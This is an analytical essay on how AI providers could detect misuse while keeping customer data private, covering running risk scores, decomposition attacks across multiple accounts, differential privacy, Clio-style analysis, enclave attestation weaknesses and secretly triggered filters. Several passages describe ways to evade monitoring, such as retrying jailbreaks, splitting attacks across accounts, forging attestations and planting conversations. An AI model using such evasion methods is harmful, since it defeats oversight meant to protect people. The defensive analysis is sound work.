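| Embeddings | Reworded copies and related requests | Possibly most of the original text |
| An encrypted summary | Patterns that depend on details | Nothing without the key, and the whole summary with it |

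Topic labels alone can reveal a trade secret. For example, they could show a competitor that a vaccine company's requests had moved from influenza to a rare virus, even if the competitor never saw a prompt.

A list of capabilities raises a different problem. Magnet never removes a mark, so an honest user can eventually fill the list. Suppose an attack has five components, and an honest security tester has a 5% chance of needing each one in any given week. After a year, each component has a 93% chance of being on the tester's list, and the chance that all five are there is about 70%. If marks expired after 30 days, the list would rarely fill up, but the system would also lose its record of the early stages of a slow attack.

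Embeddings are almost as sensitive as text. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, point to research in which attackers reconstructed the original wording from them. Their alternative removes names and other identifying details, reduces the embedding to 768 ones and zeros, and flips some of these at random. The chance of keeping each bit is

p = eᵅ / (eᵅ + 1),

where a smaller α means more privacy. At α = 2 the system flips about 92 bits, and it still matched paraphrased attacks with an F1 score of 0.94. At α = 0.25 it flips about 336 bits, which is close to the 384 that would make the fingerprint completely random, and F1 falls to 0.65.

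Fingerprints like these are well suited to detecting retried requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes close similarity among refused prompts as a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. But because the fingerprints also match paraphrases, they can confirm a guess about what a user asked. Someone who suspects that the vaccine company asked about a particular strain could write the likely question, compute its fingerprint and look for a near match. The noise makes it hard to recover an unknown prompt, but it protects a guessable prompt much less.

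An encrypted summary keeps the most detail, so who holds the key matters most. The customer could store the summary and let an enclave decrypt and update it with each request. A dishonest customer might then send back last week's version to erase the record of suspicious requests made since, so the provider would need to keep at least a version number.

### A running score and an honest researcher

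The smallest useful memory is one number per account. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk r between 0 and 1 and blocks any single request above 0.8. It also keeps a running score:

S = 0.9 × previous S + r

The factor 0.9 makes old requests fade. If an account starts at zero and every request scores 0.3, none comes close to the single-request limit, but the running score goes

0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03, 1.23, 1.41, 1.57.

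With a limit of 1.5, the system flags the account at the seventh request without having kept a word.

Suppose a virologist at the vaccine company asks seven questions about the weakened strain, each also scoring 0.3. The virologist's total is also 1.57. No rule that uses only S can separate the two accounts, wherever the limit is set, because their scores are the same. At a constant 0.3 per question, the total approaches 3 but never reaches it, so a limit of 3 would flag neither account. If there are a thousand such researchers for every attacker, a limit of 1.5 produces a thousand false flags for each correct one.

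A researcher with more varied work would not be flagged. If only every fifth request scores 0.3 and the others score zero, the running score never rises above 0.74. The fading score therefore affects specialists most, as ordinary filters do.

A provider can't tell the attacker from the virologist by the score alone. It could set a higher limit for verified laboratories, or someone, possibly the customer's own security team, could read the requests. The text is more useful for this than it was for finding the account.

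The formula would also suit the encrypted filters in the previous section, because it uses only multiplication and addition. A server could keep S encrypted and refuse further requests once S passed the limit, without the provider learning the score or the refusal. This might partly solve the problem of unlimited retries in Min and colleagues' design, which has no memory across requests. The server would have to refresh the encrypted score from time to time, and a customer could still start again with a new account.

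### One person with several accounts

A provider that ties memory to accounts loses track of a person who uses several. If seven accounts each send one request that scores 0.3, the provider has seven separate scores of 0.3, and its records may look identical whether the requests came from one person or seven. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a service can't link an attacker's identities and the attacker can keep retrying, no monitor that relies only on request records can reliably stop such attacks without blocking many harmless requests. They conclude that a defence needs something more, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones.

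Isak and Dressman suggest linking requests by payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens or internet addresses. Each can group unrelated people together. If a provider kept one running score for a university's shared internet address, seven biologists who asked one question each, one after another, would together trigger the limit. Linking by payment card would cause fewer such mistakes, but it could connect an employee's private account with their work account.

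A business customer, such as a software company, may send the requests of thousands of users through one account, and a single score for that account would mix them all. The company could attach a code to each user's requests, computed from the user's name and a secret that only the company knows. The provider could then keep a separate score for each code without learning users' names, although it would still see how each coded user behaves over time.

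Comparing activity across customers is even harder when each customer holds its own records. The monitor by Brown and colleagues (2026) puts suspicious text from every account into one shared memory. Without that shared memory, software has to copy some data from one customer's storage to another's before it can detect that two accounts are working on the same attack. That data could be fingerprints, but Gill and colleagues tested theirs only on prompt injection and designed them for separate services within one organisation.

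If OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged fingerprints of requests, they could tell that both had received the same request, but not that the same person had sent it. To link requests to one person, both companies would need a common identifier, probably based on verified identity. The resulting register would show who asks about dangerous viruses or software flaws, and which provider they use. Most of the people on it would be scientists and security professionals, and the list would be very useful to a spy or a criminal.

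### Which claims hold up, and a test for the others

The experiments suggest that detectors with memory across conversations catch misuse that single-conversation filters miss. The gains in the table range from 11 to 30 percentage points, though all come from staged attacks. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that detection requires the provider to store every prompt. Magnet did about as well without text as the competing method did with some text, and Azarafrooz's detector did worse with the complete log than with 50 selected messages.

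None of these tests measured the benefit of searching stored text again after someone discovers a new kind of attack. A provider can't recalculate an old risk score from the score alone, but a customer could store the text needed to do so just as well as the provider could.

The 30-day period has the least evidence to support it. These experiments counted requests or sessions, and none compared memory periods of different lengths in days. Attackers used the stolen API key described earlier for about three weeks, which would have fit within 30 days, but one case can't establish the right period.

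A provider could settle much of this question by replaying conversations it already stores, with staged biology and cyber campaigns mixed in. It would run the same traffic through a filter with no memory and through filters that keep a running score, a list of capabilities, a small selection of messages or the full text, testing memories of one, seven, 30 and 90 days. The provider would set each filter to flag the same share of harmless accounts, and would include working virologists and penetration testers among those accounts. It would then count how many campaigns each filter caught before the harmful step was complete.

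The test would need roughly 330 staged campaigns per design to distinguish a recall of 75% from one of 65% with reasonable confidence, or fewer if every design were tested on the same campaigns. If the full text caught many more campaigns than the smaller memories, Anthropic's case for keeping every exchange would be much stronger. If the running score or the list caught nearly as many, the provider could discard the text and keep only the score or the list. Some of the campaigns should use several accounts, because otherwise the test would only cover cases where the provider already knows which requests belong together.

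## Correcting errors and acting on flags without reading the content

A provider that can't read its customers' content can't run a replay test like that one on stored conversations, or open a flagged conversation to see whether the flag was right. When OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, The Indian Express pointed out that the company had given few details of how the system would handle false positives. OpenAI had said only that customers could investigate alerts themselves and share information if they chose to.

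### Finding errors without looking

A synthetic test set is the easiest substitute for reading user content. The provider knows which of its own examples are harmful, so it can measure both recall and the false-positive rate, but only for text that resembles the examples. Anthropic met this problem in a spring 2026 pilot. Three outside research groups wrote questions about how people use Claude, and a model answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group without showing the conversations to the researchers. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because people in WildChat use AI more casually and creatively. A misuse filter tested only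 on public chats could likewise give a provider misleading results about how it would perform on its own users' conversations.

The provider can also plant test requests in the live system from accounts that look like any other customer's. If the filter catches all 300 planted dangerous requests, the provider can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of requests like them. Planted harmless requests measure false alarms in the same way. These tests can't cover attacks the provider hasn't thought of. Planted requests also show whether the filter is running at all. One a day on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have revealed within a day that the biology filters were off, instead of after eleven months. The method also works with the encrypted filter by Min and colleagues, because the provider holds the key to its own test requests and can decrypt the result.

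Customers can volunteer examples of harmless requests that the filter blocked. The provider can learn from these what kinds of mistakes the filter makes, but not how often it makes them, because the companies with the most sensitive work will share the least. The vaccine company from the earlier sections, for example, would probably share nothing.

Labels from customers are more useful for measuring rates. Suppose a customer's security team reads all 500 flags from a million exchanges and clears 498 of them. The provider can then calculate a precision of 0.4% and a false-positive rate of about 0.05% without reading any of the exchanges. These labels can be unreliable, because an overworked team may clear everything unread and a dishonest customer will clear its own attacks. With the customer's consent, the provider could occasionally plant a staged attack in the alert queue to see whether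 anyone notices, much as companies send their employees fake phishing emails.

Missed attacks are the hardest error to measure, because the filter never flagged them and attackers don't report them. In the earlier example, one exchange in a million was harmful and the filter missed 5% of those, so it missed one attack in every 20 million exchanges. Someone reading 1,000 random exchanges a day would find one about every 55 years. A stronger model could search the unflagged exchanges much faster, but it may overlook the same attacks as the filter. Reading the content therefore helps much more with false alarms than with missed attacks, unless the reader has some idea where to look.

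### Counting with differential privacy

A provider may want to know how many flags each kind of work produces, but exact counts can reveal information about individuals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example in which 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Readers can infer that the one remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if the publisher withheld that category for being too small.

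Differential privacy prevents this kind of deduction by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of records, x and x′, that differ by a single record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

With δ set to zero, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so someone who sees the published number learns very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

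To publish one count, the provider adds a random whole number k, chosen with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). The typical size of this noise (its standard deviation) is about

√2 / ε,

or 14 at ε = 0.1. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the filter raised about 5,000 false alarms, and an error of 14 hardly matters there. It also caught nine or ten attacks. Noise at this level is ten or more in either direction 39% of the time, so a published count of attacks would be nearly worthless. Differential privacy is meant to hide whether any one person is in the data, and that includes an attacker.

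Noisy counts of flags can show that a filter update has doubled the number of blocks, but not whether the blocks were right. To estimate that, the provider can combine the counts with customers' labels. Suppose 100 customers each report how many flags they cleared as false alarms, adding noise at ε = 0.1 before sending. Each customer's noise is about 14, so the noise in the total is about 14 × √100 = 140, which is less than 3% of a total of 5,000. The provider gets a good estimate of the number of false alarms without receiving any customer's exact count. It can still see roughly how many flags each company cleared, because the noise is only large enough to hide single conversations.

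A per-conversation guarantee also gives weaker protection to someone who has many conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. A user with 25 conversations in the sample would have a combined ε of up to 25 × 0.04 = 1, the same figure Tandon (2026) gives for whole users in one step of another Google system. Even with millions of conversations, the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes.

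### What Clio can learn, and what protects its users

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method for learning from conversations in bulk. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it for the pilot described above.

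Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and they compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Groups with many flags and low ratings were probably false alarms. They included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Groups with few flags and high ratings suggested misuse that the classifiers had missed, such as translations of sexually explicit text.

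Clio can therefore find both kinds of error in real traffic, which none of the substitutes above can do. It is less suited to biological weapons, because it reports only patterns that occur in many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Its ratings can also be wrong, and Anthropic says such errors are "hard to catch" when no one can read the conversations. Anthropic warns the outside researchers that Clio's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, and that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. A provider that asked such a model whether its flags were justified could undercount its false alarms.

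Clio protects privacy in four ways. A model summarizes each conversation and then describes each group of conversations, with instructions to leave out private details both times. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any group whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups, but they give no formal guarantee, so users' privacy depends largely on models following instructions.

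For safety work, Anthropic uses a different version of Clio, without the minimum group size or the final check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that authorised staff can trace this version's results to individual accounts. Staff used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, after reading the suspicious conversations. So the evidence that Clio protects privacy comes mostly from the research version, and the version used to catch attackers identifies people by design. Both versions need stored text, and Anthropic excludes customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements from both.

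*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio's research version. The attacker knows a few facts about someone and plants conversations to make Clio reveal more about that person. With Claude models and a set of about 1,000 conversations, the attacker named the person's illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts. When the attacker answered only if confident, it was always right, but the share of people exposed fell to 2% with 100,000 conversations. The medical conversations were invented, and one of the Claude models was old.

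In August, Anthropic reported that privacy specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed. Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker would have to guess when a study was sampling and then get past random selection and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have the motive and the necessary information. The Imperial test doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the specialists worked from results Anthropic had already produced and couldn't plant conversations. The risk looks small for a large random sample, but a company with valuable secrets might still want stronger protection.

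Liu and colleagues' system Urania provides a formal privacy guarantee for the same kind of analysis. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. A model then picks a few keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, for example five from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the description from the most common keywords. An instruction hidden in a conversation can't reach the second model, because that model receives only keywords from the list.

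If a provider ran Urania on flagged conversations, it might find a group of roughly 400 labelled "fermentation", "yield" and "vaccine". The provider could then write harmless examples about fermentation and retrain the filter. But this kind of analysis is least able to help specialists, who get the most false alarms. For example, the vaccine company might gain little if hardly anyone else works on its virus, because its false alarms would form a group so small that Urania would skip it.

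Urania's software still has to read the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google has addressed this with a system that runs in enclaves. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a model inside the enclave answers set questions, such as whether the user is frustrated, and only totals with added noise leave the enclave. A provider could ask the model whether each flag was justified, as long as "can't tell" was one of the answers.

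### Who should act on a flag

A correct flag also needs a response. The filter can block the exchange automatically, the system can send the flag to the customer, or the provider can suspend the account after seeing only a category and a severity. A flag that reads "cyber misuse, high severity" could come from an employee who carelessly asked an agent to test a system the company doesn't own, a thief with the company's key, or a company that is itself the attacker.

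| Response | Careless employee | Stolen credentials | Customer is the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | Stops the request, and the employee may rephrase it | Stops the request, and the thief can try again | Stops the request, and the attacker can try again |
| Flag to the customer | The employer can talk to the employee | The customer can cancel the key | Warns the attacker |
| Suspension by the provider | The whole company loses access over one mistake | Stops the thief but also the victim | Stops the attacker until it opens another account |

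Blocking is the only response that can prevent the harm in all three cases, because nobody has to work out who is responsible first. It is also the easiest to excuse when it's wrong, since the user loses only one answer, but it does nothing to stop later attempts.

Sending the flag to the customer works well in the first two cases, which are probably the most common. A bank can find out in minutes whether an employee or a thief made a request, which the provider can't tell from the flag. The alert should go to more than one person, in case the misuse comes from the administrator's account.

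Only suspension keeps a malicious customer out, but a flag is a poor basis for suspending an account. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a company with 10,000 exchanges a day gets about five false flags daily. A provider that suspended every account after five flags would soon suspend all its large customers.

Counting flags per user works much better. If a customer sends the coded user identifiers described earlier, Anthropic can pinpoint violations more precisely, according to its *API safeguards tools*. If errors were independent, someone who sends 50 requests a day would have only about a one-in-400,000 chance of three false flags in a day. But a virologist whose work triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again the next morning. After three flags in a day, the provider could therefore block that one user and leave the rest of the company alone, but it shouldn't make the ban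 permanent. A dishonest customer could also defeat the count by giving every request a new identifier.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based solely on Clio's groups, which it treats as leads that need further checking. A provider without access to the content can't do that checking itself, but it could block at once, alert the customer, and suspend the user or account if severe flags continue and the customer doesn't give a credible explanation within a day or so. A malicious customer would get a day's warning, but the filter would still block whatever it recognised in the meantime. For the most severe biological flags, the provider might reasonably suspend before asking for an explanation.

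### Appeals when the evidence is secret

A suspended customer needs a way to show that the provider was wrong. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that OpenAI may tell users why it made a decision and may reassess the decision based on information they provide. Under Private Safety Processing, only the customer has the flagged exchange, which it can share with OpenAI to contest the decision.

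This protects privacy until the customer needs its account back. A law firm may not be allowed to disclose a client's documents, and a bank may hold nonpublic information about a merger. The vaccine company could legally share its question, but doing so would give away its research. The provider can't tell an innocent customer that keeps silent from a guilty one, since an attacker would also claim to be bound to secrecy.

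Such a customer has a few options, though OpenAI hasn't said which it would accept:

- It can ask its client for permission, which may take weeks.
- It can send a version with the names and other details removed. This works if the details don't matter, but in biology the name of the virus may decide whether the request was dangerous.
- It can write a similar question about a harmless organism and show that the filter blocks that too. This helps the provider fix the filter but doesn't prove what the original question was.
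- It can let an outside expert whom both sides trust read the exchange and report only a verdict. For privileged documents, the expert might have to be a lawyer working for the customer.
- It can have a stronger model review the exchange inside an enclave, from which only the verdict comes out.

The last two seem the most promising, because the provider gets a judgement on the actual exchange without seeing it. The customer could still hand over a different, harmless conversation. To prevent this, the provider could store a hash of each flagged exchange and check that the text under review matches it. The hash should include a random number that stays with the customer's record, so that the provider can't test guesses about what the customer asked.

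A small company may not be able to afford an expert review of a single blocked answer, and a quick automated second opinion is probably enough for that. But a person should review the case before a company loses its account.

### What the law requires providers to report

OpenAI's exception to ZDR for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material comes from a reporting duty in US law. That duty is hard to meet with a sealed filter. If the enclave can send out only a category and a severity, the provider never receives the image. If it can also send out flagged images, the customer has to trust the classifier not to flag anything else, because a false alarm would release a private image. With a fully encrypted filter like the one by Min and colleagues, the provider wouldn't know there was anything to report.

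OpenAI's announcement mentions no similar exception for biological or cyber threats, but a company announcement is only weak evidence about the law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised, which is different from one user's suspicious question. A provider may also have duties under other countries' laws or its contracts with governments.

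A duty to report suspicious questions would work less well than the duty to report abusive images. An abusive image is illegal whatever the user meant to do with it, and a reviewer can usually recognise one. A question about growing a virus is normally legal, and whether it is a concern depends on who is asking. Since most flags are false, most reports would be about innocent people. The provider would also have to keep the text of each flagged exchange for someone to check, which would end ZDR for the biologists and security professionals whom the filter most often flags by mistake.

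Lawmakers could place the duty on the customer instead. Banks already have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, using their own records. A company that confirmed an attempt to make a weapon could likewise report it without the provider needing to see the conversation. A company making the weapon itself would report nothing, so the authorities would still depend on the provider to report accounts that kept producing severe flags.

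## Can the privacy promise be checked, and what still leaks?

A customer can't watch what happens to its text on a provider's servers. It may instead have a contract, an auditor's report, its own encryption keys, an attestation from the hardware, or encryption that the provider can't undo. Some of these let the customer check much more than others.

### What a customer can check

When the provider stores the content, the customer relies mainly on the contract. For example, Anthropic has a 30-day limit but can keep flagged conversations for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. From outside, a customer can't tell whether Anthropic deleted a conversation on time or flagged it and kept it. The contract lets the customer sue over a breach but doesn't help anyone discover one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning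 test for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions.

A customer that manages its own keys has better evidence. The cloud company's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with the key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, and Anthropic doesn't control that log. But Anthropic's *Configure Google Cloud KMS for CMEK* warns that this logging is off by default on Google Cloud. A customer that doesn't turn it on has no record of these operations.

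An auditor can inspect the system on customers' behalf. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks of work reviewing the enclaves behind WhatsApp's AI features and found 28 issues, eight of them serious (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). By early September 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its new monitoring system. Audits also go out of date. Meta has revised its description of the WhatsApp system twice since that review, most recently in October 2026 (*Private Processing for WhatsApp*, 2025).

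| Arrangement | What the customer can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores content | The contract and, for some customers, a log of staff access | That the provider deletes the text and logs every access |
| The customer stores content | Its own storage and key logs | What the provider's software does with text it has decrypted |
| Sealed hardware | An attestation for each session | The chip, and whoever reviewed the program |
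| Encrypted data | The software that encrypts its text | The mathematics, and that the server runs the agreed filter |

Only encrypted processing protects the customer's text even if the provider cheats. A server that runs the wrong program on encrypted text still can't read it. The server may return a wrong answer or skip the filter, which is a problem for safety more than for privacy.

### Why a valid attestation may not be enough

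An attestation covers only what the hardware has measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after the measurement. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to make the enclave run extra code that copied out every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. The measurement also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A dishonest operator could have altered those tables to reach protected memory.

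The way phones checked the attestation had two other flaws. Phones relied on the firmware's own report of its security updates, so outdated firmware could have reported updates it didn't have. The attestation also contained no random number from the phone, so someone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to pose as Meta.

Meta fixed these four problems before launch. Of the 28 issues, it fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to mistakes in building the system and doesn't think they discredit enclaves, but it expects other companies to make similar mistakes. OpenAI's Private Inference is newer, and customers would be wise to wait for a comparable audit before sending it their most sensitive text.

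Outsiders also have to be able to reproduce the measurement from published source code. Trail of Bits found that outsiders couldn't do this for WhatsApp's system, though Meta has since made some progress. Users' phones also compare the measurement with a record kept by a third party, as Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes. This comparison makes it harder to give one person a special version of the software, but it doesn't show what the software does.

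Only the chip companies can rebuild the processor's firmware, its lowest layer of software, because the source is closed. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that this firmware is at least the same for every user, so an operator can't use it to target one customer. The manufacturers' keys are a bigger concern. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who can certify keys in a manufacturer's name can produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. Open chip designs could reduce this dependence on manufacturers, and some Chromebooks already contain security components based on them, but outsiders still can't easily check how a factory made a particular chip.

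### Weaknesses in the chips

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, also worked on the newest Intel and AMD enclaves. The TEE.fail researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used cheap electronics to extract secret keys, SC Media reports. They could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because it relies on the enclave in the main processor, according to SecurityWeek.

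An attestation forged for nonexistent software passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A customer could therefore check everything correctly and still send its text to a computer with no protection.

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position, and neither company plans a fix. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

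For misuse filters, it matters who controls the data centre. If OpenAI or Anthropic rents machines from a cloud company, the AI provider's staff can't easily tamper with them, and the customer mainly has to trust the cloud company's physical security. If the AI provider owns the data centre, the party the customer distrusts has physical access to the machines, and Schneier's objection applies in full.

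A forger may not need access to the provider's machines. Phones running WhatsApp originally accepted attestations from machines that didn't belong to Meta, so a forger might have needed only a key extracted from a chip bought elsewhere. Meta responded by restricting which processors its system accepts and publishing the identities of approved machines. Other providers could do the same without waiting for new chips.

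Side-channel attacks can work without physical access. They infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or a processor's performance statistics. Manufacturers can patch many of these weaknesses, so the check on security updates matters. In April 2026, Trail of Bits warned that researchers had publicly shown how to extract keys from older versions of AMD's enclave firmware.

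Some information leaks even when the enclave works perfectly. In the sealed router that Xie and colleagues built, the operator still sees the length of each request and answer, the timing, how fast text arrives, and the number of tokens. A refusal might take 40 tokens where an answer takes 800, so an observer could often guess that the filter had blocked something. A provider could pad every reply to the same length using little extra bandwidth. To hide the timing as well, it would have to make every user wait as long as the slowest answer.

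WhatsApp also tries to hide which user sent a request. A relay run by another company conceals the user's internet address, and anonymous credentials show only that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user. It would be hard to do the same for the vaccine company from the earlier sections, because its provider has to know which customer to bill and whose flags to count.

### Secret filters and open ones

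Customers can't check what a classifier looks for unless the provider publishes it, but publishing it lets attackers practise against a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their classifiers secret, and by early September neither had disclosed the specific criteria its new monitoring uses to decide what is unsafe.

A provider could publish the filter's rules in plain language and keep the trained model secret. The vaccine company would then know that the filter is meant to detect help with growing dangerous viruses, not unpublished vaccine data. The company would still have to trust that the model follows those rules. Very detailed rules would also help attackers, for example by showing which techniques the provider considers most dangerous.

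*Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, describes a way to test a secret model with secret questions inside an enclave, much like the *Attestable Audits* scheme described earlier. The developer and the tester also review each other's code, and both must approve it before anything runs. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

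Trask and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on independent verification of AI, supplied questions from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The UK's institute and Anthropic ran an earlier trial in 2024 with GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data.

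An auditor could test a misuse filter on dangerous questions and on harmless texts about mergers, strikes, opposition parties and journalists' sources. If the filter flagged many of the harmless texts, it would be detecting more than the provider admits.

The pilot doesn't yet show that a tester can do this without trusting the developer. Google supplied the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, because Gemini depends on proprietary functions that Google judged too difficult to replace for this project, but it accepted the set-up anyway. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to break the protection, but the TEE.fail researchers broke similar protections without that help. The pilot used Intel's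 enclave technology and an NVIDIA H100, the kind of combination that TEE.fail affects.

Better engineering could fix most of that, but a hidden trigger is harder to rule out. If an auditor tries 10,000 harmless texts and the filter flags none, the auditor can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 0.03% of similar texts. A filter secretly trained to react to one person's name could still pass easily, because that name might appear in only one text in a million. The test would find the trigger only if the auditor thought to include the name. Passing a double-blind test is therefore good evidence that a filter doesn't search broadly for forbidden subjects, but weak evidence that it doesn't search for a particular person.

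The tests would also have to be quick to repeat, because providers change their filters often. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computation does.

### How much a flag reveals

Suppose a flag has four possible categories and three levels of severity. Together with "no flag", this makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible outcomes, so each request can reveal at most

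log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits.

An honest filter reveals much less, because it almost always reports nothing. If it flags 0.05% of requests, with the flags spread evenly over the 12 kinds, it reveals about 0.008 bits per request on average. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day would reveal about 80 bits a day, roughly the information in 80 letters of English.

A filter designed to leak text would have to flag 12 of every 13 requests to reach the full 3.7 bits per request. A customer that received copies of the flags would notice this within minutes.

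These figures measure how much information gets out, not how much it matters. Take the earlier example of a filter secretly trained to report "cyber misuse, low severity" when a document mentions a takeover bid. Suppose one of the provider's 1,000 business customers is planning such a bid, and the filter recognises 99% of documents about it and wrongly flags 0.1% of others. If it reads one document from each customer, it will flag about two companies on average, and one of them will usually be the bidder. A second document from each would probably identify the bidder, giving the provider a very valuable secret through a couple of flags that look routine.

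The same method could find the one newspaper that has a leaked document, or the one employee who wrote about a union. Limiting the size of a flag cannot prevent this, because one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

### Could private monitoring become surveillance?

Critics of scanning on people's own devices have already argued against systems like these. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with an encrypted list. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30, and then its staff would review them.

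Cryptographers and civil-liberties groups objected that only Apple's policy limited the system to abuse images. A government could order Apple to add a protest leaflet or a banned cartoon to the list of images the system scanned for, and users couldn't read the list to find out. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by fourteen security researchers, argued that such scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone and can be expanded to other material. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later made the same argument as its critics, warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

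The episode also showed how hard it is to keep a filter secret when it runs on the user's device. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted an early version of the fingerprinting software and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such false matches. An AI provider that moved its filter to customers' computers would have the same problem, and attackers could also remove the filter.

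In some ways the objection applies more strongly to AI filters. Apple's system could recognise only particular images and slightly altered copies, so a censor needed an example of each picture it wanted to find. A language model can look for an idea, such as criticism of a president, in any wording and many languages. Changing the target of an installed filter may take only a new rule and some synthetic examples, the same method that lets providers update their biology filters quickly.

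Better privacy could make surveillance easier. When people have to read conversations, surveillance is expensive, and an employee who sees an improper search can refuse to carry it out or tell a journalist. An automated system can search without any employee seeing it. Customers will also send it more sensitive material because they believe nobody can read it. And once a provider runs such a system, it can no longer tell a government that it has no means of searching private conversations. It can only say that it doesn't want to, which a court may not accept.

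Gloria Z calls the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, and proposes making the monitoring itself open to inspection. Auditors could use attestations to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance, just as they would check that a company is filtering for misuse.

A public log of rule changes would help with this. The provider would enter a hash of every new version of the program, the filter and its rules, and customers' software would refuse any version that wasn't in the log. A government could then no longer order a secret change for one customer, because the change would appear in the public log. WhatsApp's system is a partial precedent. The review by NCC Group (2025) covered public proofs for the instructions given to the language models as well as for the enclave software.

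But a hash shows only that something changed. If Anthropic retrained its biology filter, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had closed a new jailbreak or added a politician's name. The provider could publish the rules along with the hash and let auditors in several countries test each version before release. Urgent changes could be released before testing, but expire after a week unless the auditors approved them.

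Fixed categories would stop a provider from openly adding "political dissent" to the list, since customers would see the change in the enclave's measurement. The provider could still secretly flag dissent as "cyber misuse", as in the takeover example. A customer that receives the alerts, as in the two customer-held systems, might notice this. But that doesn't protect employees when the customer is their employer, which might want a filter that finds union organisers.

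A limit on the number of flags would make bulk searches harder. With at most ten flags a day on 10,000 requests, the filter could send out only about 150 bits, including the information conveyed by which requests it flagged. The provider could still block any number of dangerous requests, because blocking a request doesn't require reporting it. But the limit would still allow a search for one person, and an attacker could use up the day's flags by triggering the filter with harmless-looking requests before sending dangerous ones.

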